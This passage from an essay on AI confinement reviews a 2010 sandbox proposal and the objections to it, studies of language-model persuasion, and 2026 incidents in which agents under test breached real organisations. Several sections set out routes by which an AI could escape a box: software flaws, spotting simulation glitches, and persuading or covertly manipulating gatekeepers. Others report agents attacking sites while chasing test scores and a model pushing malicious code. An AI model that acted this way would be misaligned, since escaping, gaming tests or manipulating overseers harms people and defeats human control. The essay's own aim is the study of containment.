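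An acceleration could also stop. A computing routine that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold, however clever its designer. The hard parts of the work may delay progress even after the easy parts speed up, and researchers may run short of data or of computing power for experiments. Political opposition can also slow progress. In the United States, local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These limits resemble the ones Hanson had in mind when he complained that Yudkowsky left out what slows growth. They might give the people confining an AI a pause after its abilities rose rapidly, but the pause could come when the AI was already too capable to confine.

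In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, would triple in speed by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong records gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is not directly comparable with theirs, because an AI could do all the research and still find each advance harder than the last. I. J. Good, the mathematician who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but on the economists' account it would follow only if the returns to research were high enough.

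If an acceleration comes, Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be uneven. AIs would probably gain most in work whose results a machine can check, such as mathematics and programming. An AI can learn within seconds whether an attack on a program worked and try again, much faster than it could test arguments on a wary human. The gap could therefore open first in the skills needed to find software leaks, with persuasion improving more slowly. Jailers who judged the danger by talking to the AI could then underestimate it.

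## A sandbox proposal on LessWrong, 2010, and how it was received

In 2010 LessWrong contributor Jacob Cannell proposed a way to judge AIs without talking to them. In his post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, programmers raise a community of human-like AIs inside a simulated world and never reveal that anything exists outside it. The AIs believe they are human, which is rational given their evidence. The programmers watch how the AIs live before trusting any of them. Hanson's 1998 scheme also relied on watching AIs in contained environments, but Hanson did not explain how to keep them from noticing the test.

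### A world with no visible outside

Cannell expected the first capable AIs to have designs loosely inspired by the brain, and to surpass people in speed before other abilities. Since signals take longer to cross a bigger machine, he thought a society of small, fast minds more likely than one enormous mind. He guessed that by about 2020 to 2030, rendering a convincing virtual world would take less computing power than running the minds living in it. The operators could pause or rewind it and listen to any inhabitant's inner monologue.

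Much of the post is about religion, because an inhabitant who believes in a creator is closer to believing in programmers. Cannell's default was a consistent world with no sign of a maker. The operators would intervene only through dreams, small changes to the scenery, or minor characters they played themselves. Alternatively, they could pose as a god who performed miracles, promised heaven, threatened hell and told the inhabitants to concentrate on their work.

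He also wanted to tamper with the inhabitants' science so that brains looked more powerful than they are and computers less powerful. The inhabitants would then think that AI was a long way off. But too much tampering would spoil the research he hoped to get from them, which included faster computers and uploading (copying a human mind onto a machine). He therefore suggested separate worlds, one for studying brains, where computers lagged far behind, and another for studying computers.

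The pretence would end eventually. The makers might keep it up until mind uploading let people think as fast as the AIs, or they might "promote" the most ethical inhabitants into the real world.

The plan is strongest against the persuasion claim, because AIs that have never heard of a gatekeeper will not try to persuade one. It also addresses Brown's complaint that even a mild transhuman would fake its morality. An inhabitant may still deceive its neighbours, but it has no reason to fake morality for examiners it doesn't know about. The version with a god loses this advantage, since anyone who expects heaven or hell has a motive to behave well, whatever their real character.

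The plan does less to block the other routes. Inhabitants who don't suspect that an outside world exists won't look for a way out, though they could stumble on a software flaw. Cannell wanted to use their research, so the claim about output still applies. Promoting inhabitants also means releasing them, and people who profit from their work would have the usual reasons to ask for more promotions.

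### Ten-year-olds and a brilliant adult

LessWrong's readers voted the post down, and Cannell said it had lost him all his karma, the points members earn from one another's votes. One critic explained the downvotes by calling the idea one of the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly" against an AI smarter than humans. The critic suggested asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could play the same trick on a brilliant adult manipulator. The critic also took Cannell for a newcomer and told him to try ideas on the site's open thread first, because ten days was too short to learn which ones had known "fatal flaws".

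Cannell replied that this was not his first post, and that he had read the AI-box posts and *That Alien Message* but found no earlier discussion of his idea. He pointed out that the prisoners in the story learn about their captors because the captors reveal themselves. In his sandbox, information would enter once, during construction, and after that could only leave. The critic apologised for misjudging his experience, but still thought the site's welcome page needed a warning about such proposals.

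Other members complained that a post about Friendly AI was off topic. One wrote that LessWrong was for discussing human rationality and was the successor to Overcoming Bias, "not the SL4 mailing list". Some of the downvotes were probably about this and not about boxing.

The comparison with children weakens Cannell's proposal less than it seems to. An ordinary adult knows what children are and that they play tricks, and has spent a lifetime in a world that children didn't build. Cannell's AIs would be more like an adult whom children had raised from birth in a world they had invented. That adult might still become suspicious, but it is no longer obvious how soon.

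Cannell's reply also has a weakness. Dreams, minor characters and rearranged scenery all carry information into the world after its construction, as does every repair the operators make while the simulation runs. The operators can't steer the inhabitants without giving up the one-way rule, and each intervention is a possible clue.

### Telescopes and notebooks

The reply Cannell called the most cogent came from a reader who thought the inhabitants would soon find flaws in their world. Computer games look realistic partly because they don't let players build a microscope, a telescope or a particle accelerator. Players accept the wall at the edge of a level, but the inhabitants would have no reason to. They would keep building instruments until one showed that their world was fake, and could then feed their makers false information while they planned what to do.

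Cannell answered that a person looking through a microscope takes in no more information per second than a person looking at a wall. The simulation has to draw only what somebody is looking at, and it could use astronomers' existing data for the view through a telescope. He also offered dreams as evidence that producing a convincing world doesn't take far more computing power than a brain has.

This deals with the work of drawing each picture, but the pictures also have to agree with one another. Scientists keep notebooks and photographs, which they can compare. 10,000 stored observations make nearly 50 million pairs, and a mismatch in any pair could be a clue. Dreams are a poor precedent because the dreamer rarely checks anything. Cannell admitted that dreams are inconsistent, and thought a simulation could do better.

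Given enough time, a community of scientists about as able as ours might find a flaw in the sandbox, so the objection does not require a superintelligence. The operators' best defence is to rewind to a point before the discovery and repair the flaw, but first they have to notice the discovery. If they catch 95 per cent of discoveries, they have probably missed at least one by the fourteenth.

Cannell thought they could catch them by turning the inhabitants' inner monologues into text and searching it as people search the web. The search would have to be automatic. If 10,000 inhabitants each thought 150 words a minute and lived a thousand times faster than their makers, they would produce 1.5 billion words in each of the makers' minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute would see one word in six million. A search would find an inhabitant who wondered whether the world was a computer program,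 but it might miss one who had noticed something odd about starlight and had not yet drawn a conclusion.

### Clues about the makers

The critic who had brought up the ten-year-olds then gave a better argument. A world that seems to have no maker must grow out of simple laws, because anything more complicated looks designed. But running those laws from the beginning of the world until a civilisation arose would take far too much computing, and if the makers took shortcuts, the inhabitants could find the traces. Posing as a perfect god would be just as hard, because sloppy programming would show the inhabitants that their maker was not perfect.

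Cannell replied that physics already supplies the simple laws, and that the makers could start their world only a few generations back. They would then have to invent everything older, from fossils to buried cities, and make it all consistent. He thought his critics greatly overestimated the inhabitants' chances of seeing through this, and asked how any of them knew that they were not living in a simulation themselves. The critic claimed to be sure only that they were not in one written by less intelligent minds. When somebody asked about less intelligent makers with very fast computers, the critic narrowed the claim to makers with noticeably limited computing power. This was a real concession, because it made the argument depend on the makers' computing resources rather than their intelligence.

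Two other readers doubted the simulated world would be worth building. One thought a cure for cancer discovered in an approximate copy of our world was unlikely to work in the original. The other compared the plan to unlocking a box with a key locked inside it, since anyone who understood the world and the mind well enough to simulate both would have little left to learn from the result.

Both have a point about medicine, because the makers would have to know how an untested drug behaves before they could simulate it correctly. But a proof about prime numbers is as valid inside a simulation as outside, and a sorting program is as fast. So the inhabitants could do useful work in mathematics and programming, although the makers might be unable to check the code they were then running.

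### What an escape requires

Cannell defined a "Mind Prison" as a world so detailed and consistent that minds up to a certain level of intelligence would be very unlikely to form correct beliefs about the outside. He added in parentheses that such beliefs were necessary for escape. One reader objected that the whole scheme rested on this unjustified claim, since Cannell had no way to know what a superintelligence would need. Cannell had cited *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose home town is a television set, as an inspiration. Its hero notices that something is odd and keeps probing it until the deception fails, without first working out the truth.

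Cannell answered that some worlds contain too little information for anyone inside to discover what lies outside. His example was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that reasons by Solomonoff induction. If AIXI lived inside the arcade game Pac-Man, a few rules would explain everything it saw. Countless longer explanations would fit equally well, including one in which apes evolve, invent computers and trap AIXI in a game. Since nothing in the game favours the longer explanations, AIXI has to prefer the few rules.

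The argument is sound for a flawless game, but flaws weaken it. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose the hypothesis that the world has makers takes 100 bits more than the hypothesis that it has none. Its odds then start at about one to 10³⁰, and in a flawless world they never improve. But if the inhabitants find a glitch that is 1,000 times likelier in an artificial world than in a natural one, the odds rise by a factor of 1,000, and ten independent glitches of this kind bring them to about even. Pac-Man may produce no such glitches, but a world with chemistry, weather and history has many more places for them.

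The reader's point about Truman holds either way. An inhabitant could exploit a glitch as a source of free energy and corrupt the computer's memory outside the simulation without ever having thought about programmers. But to harm the outside world deliberately, it would have to learn something about that world, so correct beliefs matter more for using an escape than for achieving one.

### Which objections needed a superintelligence

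Some replies didn't fit Cannell's proposal well. One reader more or less assumed that the AI would persuade its creators to let it out, because "humans are not secure", the phrase from Yudkowsky's AI-box page. Cannell rightly called this an unreasonable leap when the AI doesn't believe it has creators. The argument is a good one for an AI that talks to its gatekeeper, but the AI in Cannell's sandbox doesn't know it has one. The argument becomes relevant if the sandbox's inhabitants discover the operators and find a way to address them.

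The operators might also change sides without anyone trying to persuade them. A reader asked Cannell whether he realised he was suggesting "putting an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". An operator who had listened to the inhabitants' thoughts for years might well come to share that objection and decide to free them.

Another reader insisted that a superintelligence would find any flaw and leave no time to correct it. That reader ignored the pause button Cannell had given his operators, and assumed a kind of AI that Cannell didn't expect. Cannell thought AIs would be more like very fast, clever people than like Powers. He argued that the brain's way of learning was close to the best possible, and that a single giant mind was physically unrealistic. As evidence, he cited estimates that the brains of humans, elephants and whales had all levelled off at 100 to 200 billion neurons.

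Cannell's readers were unconvinced. One pointed out that a brain takes decades to solve simple physics problems. Another thought it very unlikely that civilisation had appeared just when human intelligence reached its maximum, since civilisation had appeared almost as soon as people were capable of it. Cannell also used the board game Go as an example. No program could yet beat the best humans at it, though he guessed that one might in about five years. A program beat one of the world's leading players in 2016, close to his forecast, so the example no longer supports his argument.

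Cannell's post had conceded that AIs would become harder to monitor, and more likely to detect flaws, as they accelerated towards superintelligence, so the two sides disagreed mostly about the gap claim. The forum's earlier arguments did not refute a sandbox for AIs of roughly human ability, and the first critics dismissed it largely from habit. Readers replying to Cannell developed better objections, about instruments, shortcuts and history.

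His critics also denied that human-like minds would be safe to release. One noted that people treat near-equals fairly well but often abuse those with less power. Cannell granted that Friendliness was a much higher standard than human morality, and presented the sandbox as an extra safeguard. An inhabitant's kindness to its neighbours would be sincere, but poor evidence of how it would treat people a thousand times slower than itself.

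### How settled the view was

Confinement proposals met similar replies elsewhere on the site. In one thread, somebody suggested boxing an AI with hidden triggers that would go off if it entered dangerous territory. The reply was that a transhuman mind could easily model a human one and would trick its guards into revealing where the triggers were. This argument depends on the AI being far more intelligent than its guards and talking with them at length, and guards who were never told where the triggers were could not reveal them.

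*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, another LessWrong post, gave a reason for pessimism from outside the box debates. Its author had taken up cryptography partly to help defend people against beings like the Blight, a malign superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. The author gave up that hope because the economics of security seemed to favour the attacker in every field except cryptography. There, each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the defender. Adding a second wall to a box doesn't give the same advantage, since one overlooked flaw may let a prisoner through both.

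One commenter dissented, claiming to have beaten a computer at chess despite being an awful player, because the program couldn't press the button on the clock and ran out of time. The commenter argued that an unfriendly AI might likewise have "huge blind spots", and that people could win by moving the contest to where it was weak. Quarantine and antibiotics work this way against microbes, which have gone through vastly more generations of evolution than we have.

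One reader replied that he had beaten many quadriplegics at chess by the same method. Another said that enemies with a convenient weakness belong in films, and that an AI strong enough to attack humanity but too weak to succeed was very unlikely. A third expected a superintelligence to find and remove its blind spots, because any weakness might let people destroy it before it achieved its goal. The commenter answered that some blind spots prevent a mind from noticing them, and that nobody knew enough about possible minds to say how many would remain.

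The dissenter had the stronger argument in this last exchange, at least for an AI in a box. People usually discover what they are bad at by failing at it, and a sealed AI has few chances to fail at anything in the outside world. But a jailer can't rely on a weakness that nobody has found, and a blind spot doesn't help the jailer if the AI is strong in every skill it needs to escape.

The reader who expected a superintelligence to remove its blind spots had made an exception for any that were "very carefully engineered". Cannell's sandbox is an attempt to engineer such a blind spot by building an AI that is good at everything except knowing where it is. The sandbox could work only if the makers controlled everything the AI had ever learned.

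Others defended boxes as one precaution among many. In a later thread about the AI-box games, a commenter wrote that boxing fails only in the way locks, passwords and seatbelts do. Like Armstrong, the commenter thought a flawed box was better than none, and added that a Friendly AI with slightly wrong goals may be as bad as an unfriendly one. Someone replied that if you believe your AI is Friendly and your rivals' AIs probably aren't, keeping yours boxed is the greater risk. In Cannell's own thread, a reader who saw many problems with boxing still wanted the community to compare better and worse boxes, because somebody was likely to try one. The reader also suggested freezing the simulation automatically if the AIs became too complex or showed signs of suspicion.

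Cannell returned to the idea in September 2022 in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, where he called his earlier post "prescient but flawed". In the new version, the inhabitants live in low-technology or fantasy worlds and study magic. Magic is a difficult puzzle that they have practical reasons to solve, so the makers can see how inventive they are, and it can include counterparts of nuclear weapons. Since a spell is useless outside the simulation, nobody has to simulate real chemistry or decide whether to trust the inhabitants' discoveries. Cannell also wanted religions in which no god judged how kindly people behaved, which removes the main fault of his earlier world with a god.

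The post earned 63 points on LessWrong. The Bayesian Investor blog's review, *LOVE in a simbox* (2022), called it "very interesting" and said it might have important implications for making AIs safe.

In this version the makers mainly test designs, not individual AIs. Once a design has reliably produced decent inhabitants, they train a new AI of the same design outside the sandbox. Cannell estimated that this could add as little as one training run, so a project that would otherwise need nine would need ten. But the tenth AI would know about humans, computers and its own abilities, and the makers could not learn from the first nine how an AI with that knowledge would behave.

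## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about the claims

When Yudkowsky tested the persuasion claim in 2002, he had to play the AI himself. By 2025, researchers could have real AI systems argue with thousands of people and measure how much people's views changed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the first comparisons with human persuaders, language models matched or beat people in some studies and lost to them in others. It attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context.

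### Debaters, canvassers and donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against much better human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

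The AIs were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They moved people by about 13 points on average, more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
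| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The gap then narrowed, but the improvement was small enough to be chance. After the researchers allowed for luck, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI's average.

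In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, about 3.2 times as much. This multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so Claude could have been less than twice as effective as the canvassers or more than ten times as effective.

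Claude's lead over the canvassers came mostly from larger gifts. It raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person, but persuaded only about six more people in every hundred to give anything. Even if each of those six had given the whole pound, they would account for only 6 pence of the difference. A gatekeeper either releases the AI or doesn't, so his choice is more like deciding whether to give than deciding how much.

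### A flood of facts

The forum writers expected a superintelligence to win by understanding the human mind. Yudkowsky imagined it manipulating people, and Armstrong thought it would find each gatekeeper's weaknesses. The AIs in these experiments won in a cruder way, by replying with an average of 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (the estimate was 0.0 points, give or take 1.7).

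The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

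An earlier and larger set of experiments had supported the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 per cent more persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as framing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

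This is limited evidence against the idea that present AIs win by finding personal weaknesses, because the models had only a few facts about each person, such as their age, politics and initial opinion. A boxed AI that talked to the same gatekeeper for a year would know him far better.

Across all the models in the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasion. At that rate, another ten points would take roughly two million times as much computing power. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were about equal in size and differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. Persuasiveness can therefore rise sharply between versions of a model that look alike from outside, and a jailer who has tested one version shouldn't assume that the result holds for the next. The trend across these models also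 doesn't rule out that a much better mind would find a different way to persuade.

About 30 per cent of the models' claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with 16 per cent on average. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2025 research, telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

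A second conversation can undo some of the effect of a deceptive one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase. A gatekeeper who must discuss each session with a colleague before acting would have a similar chance to recover, provided the colleague can tell which claims were false.

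These results suggest limiting the AI to 50 words every minute and a half on the box's text terminal, an easy precaution that would remove the advantage these experiments measured. The AI would still argue as well as a coached champion debater, however, and Yudkowsky had won his games with only a human's ability. The limit would also make the AI much less useful, since most protein designs, for example, would be too long to send in 50 words.

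### People with a reason to say no

Most of the people in the political experiments had no reason to resist persuasion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied people who did, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Another 354 people earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer. Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice "may or may not be helpful".

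Claude persuaded people to give the answer it argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. It was harder to talk people into a wrong answer that would cost them money, but Claude succeeded on 45.7 per cent of these questions and the humans on 35.4 per cent. People working alone got about 30 per cent wrong anyway. Claude's arguments lowered their accuracy from 70 to 55 per cent, and the humans' arguments lowered it by about 8 percentage points. Claude therefore changed roughly one in five would-be right answers to wrong ones, about twice as many as the humans did.

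Claude was about 13 points more persuasive than the humans on the first question, but its advantage shrank by about a point with each further question. People seem to have learned to distrust it. Their rate of agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent after it had argued for a wrong answer while they stayed confident of the right one. Agreement with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also became less persuasive with each question.

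Yudkowsky's 1999 warning that a gatekeeper who keeps talking will eventually lose may therefore be too pessimistic, because the risk can fall if the AI gives itself away and the gatekeeper remembers. But the quiz takers had an unusual advantage, because they already knew some of the answers. A gatekeeper would rarely know whether the AI is safe to release, which is the question that matters most.

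People can be persuaded even when they know that something is trying to persuade them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, picked at random, were promoted. With an ordinary search page, 22.4 per cent chose a promoted book. With a chatbot that argued for the promoted books, 61.2 per cent did. When the researchers warned chatbot users beforehand and labelled the promoted books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

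In another version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its persuasion. It then persuaded 40.7 per cent, and people identified the promoted books with less than 10 per cent accuracy. This is a mild form of the unnoticed persuasion that Yudkowsky feared in 1999. Concealment roughly halved the chatbot's effect. This suggests that a gatekeeper who watches for manipulation benefits even if he fails to see it, because he forces the AI to be subtle.

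Warnings work better when they arrive during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which people followed an AI's biased advice 71.7 per cent of the time without help and 53.7 per cent with one kind of warning at the moment of manipulation. The other interventions made no significant difference. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 120 people in which an AI with a hidden aim achieved it in 65.4 per cent of decisions, and in 30.4 per cent when a second AI privately warned the person. An adviser outside the conversation can therefore help a gatekeeper considerably, but a safeguard that still fails three times in ten would not reliably keep an AI contained.

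### The distance from the persuasion claim

The persuasion claim is about a gatekeeper who believes that a release could be a catastrophe and has firmly decided to refuse. The shoppers who ended up with a promoted e-book and the people who changed their opinion of a policy weren't guarding anything, and they lost very little or nothing by being persuaded.

The size of the shift also matters. Suppose a gatekeeper rates his agreement with releasing the AI at 5 out of 100. A shift of 13 points takes him to 18, and he still refuses. The 2025 researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination they could find would move people who initially disagreed an average of 26.5 points toward agreement, which would take him to 31.5. But an individual can move much further than the average.

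The most worrying result for a gatekeeper is that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after a 15-minute conversation with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the various groups of humans. But some of these opponents were only slightly against the policy, and few had probably thought hard about it before. The result shows that opposition alone is a weak defence, but not how much a firm decision to refuse would add.

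In some ways, persuasion was harder for the AI in the experiments than it would be from a box. The AI had one short conversation with a stranger and followed a fixed strategy. A boxed AI could talk to its gatekeeper every day, try different approaches, and offer him things he badly wanted. Repetition hurt the persuader in the quiz, but that persuader openly argued for wrong answers half the time.

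The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on new donations. This supports the compulsory delay before release that SoundLogic's change of mind had suggested, but the delay might have to be long. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a gatekeeper who waited a day or even a week before deciding might still be largely under the AI's influence.

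### A closer experiment

A better test would use people who had said publicly that they would never release the AI. Each would spend two hours as a gatekeeper, under the AI-box games' ban on trickery and on real bribes or threats. Some would talk to an AI that tried to be let out, some to a human player, and some to a chatbot that never asked for anything. The chatbot group would show how many people give in from boredom or curiosity.

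The gatekeeper also needs a good reason to refuse. The researchers could promise to give £500 to a charity of his choice unless he released the AI. Giving in would then hurt somebody else, as a real release might, whereas a cash prize would only appeal to his self-interest.

If 300 such gatekeepers all held out, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the AI's chance of success in one session was below about 1 per cent. The gifts would cost £150,000, which any large AI company could afford. The result would be only partly reassuring, because a gatekeeper who had 230 sessions in a year, each with a constant 1 per cent risk, would have a 90 per cent chance of giving in at least once. To show that a box was safe for a year, the researchers would need to test many more people or follow the same people for months.

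Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) wrote in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that the threat had been "acknowledged in the literature, but not yet systematically studied". They also cited a case outside the laboratory in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during an evaluation, tried to get people on an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

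In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a maintainer, one of the volunteers or staff who decide what goes into a software project, refused an AI's deceptive request. This counts a little against the idea that people can't say no to an AI when it matters. But an AI with access to the outside can approach many people. If each has only a 1 per cent chance of agreeing, 300 requests give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A sealed AI with a single gatekeeper has to persuade that one person, which is one of the best arguments for using a box.

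### Leaks in the test environments

The evidence for the side-channel claim came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026).

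None of these systems was a superintelligence. Their success supports the first issue Yudkowsky raised in 1998, that software has security holes, and fits the expectation that AIs might become good at finding leaks before they become overwhelming persuaders. The boxes were also poor, and in Anthropic's tests the models got past a boundary that the company's own staff had misconfigured. These cases are little evidence of whether a clever mind can escape from a correctly built box.

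That does little to help the case for boxing, because the side-channel claim is about boxes built by humans, and humans make mistakes in setting them up. Companies with ample money, expert staff and strong reasons to avoid embarrassment made such mistakes repeatedly within a few months. Atkins's 1998 vault, with no network connection, would have been a stricter test than these environments, but its staff would also have had to maintain it without error for years.

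### Whether the first leak is the last

The same incidents count against the one-failure claim, at least for AIs at this level. Systems escaped, people found out, and the companies stopped some of their work to make repairs. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic halted its external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies therefore had a chance to learn from weaker systems, which they would not get if the gap claim were true.

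The time they took to find out is less encouraging. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's cases went back to April, so some were about three months old or more when the company made them public. In "That Alien Message" the humans needed three days. An AI that could do irreparable harm within a week of escaping would have had time to do it before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

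The agents' aims probably made recovery easier too. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand how the test's scoring worked. Agents pursuing a better score had little reason to hide, copy themselves elsewhere or resist when OpenAI tried to contain them. An equally capable AI trying to stay free might have been much harder to find and remove, so the recovery is weaker evidence of people's ability to contain an AI than it first appears.

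The record also omits any escape that nobody noticed, so it can make containment look more successful than it was. One known case is enough to establish that a leak can be survivable, but the known cases can't show what share of leaks people discover, or how soon.

OpenAI paused in August and strengthened its controls, but an agent still got online during training in September. With these systems, the second failure was as survivable as the first.
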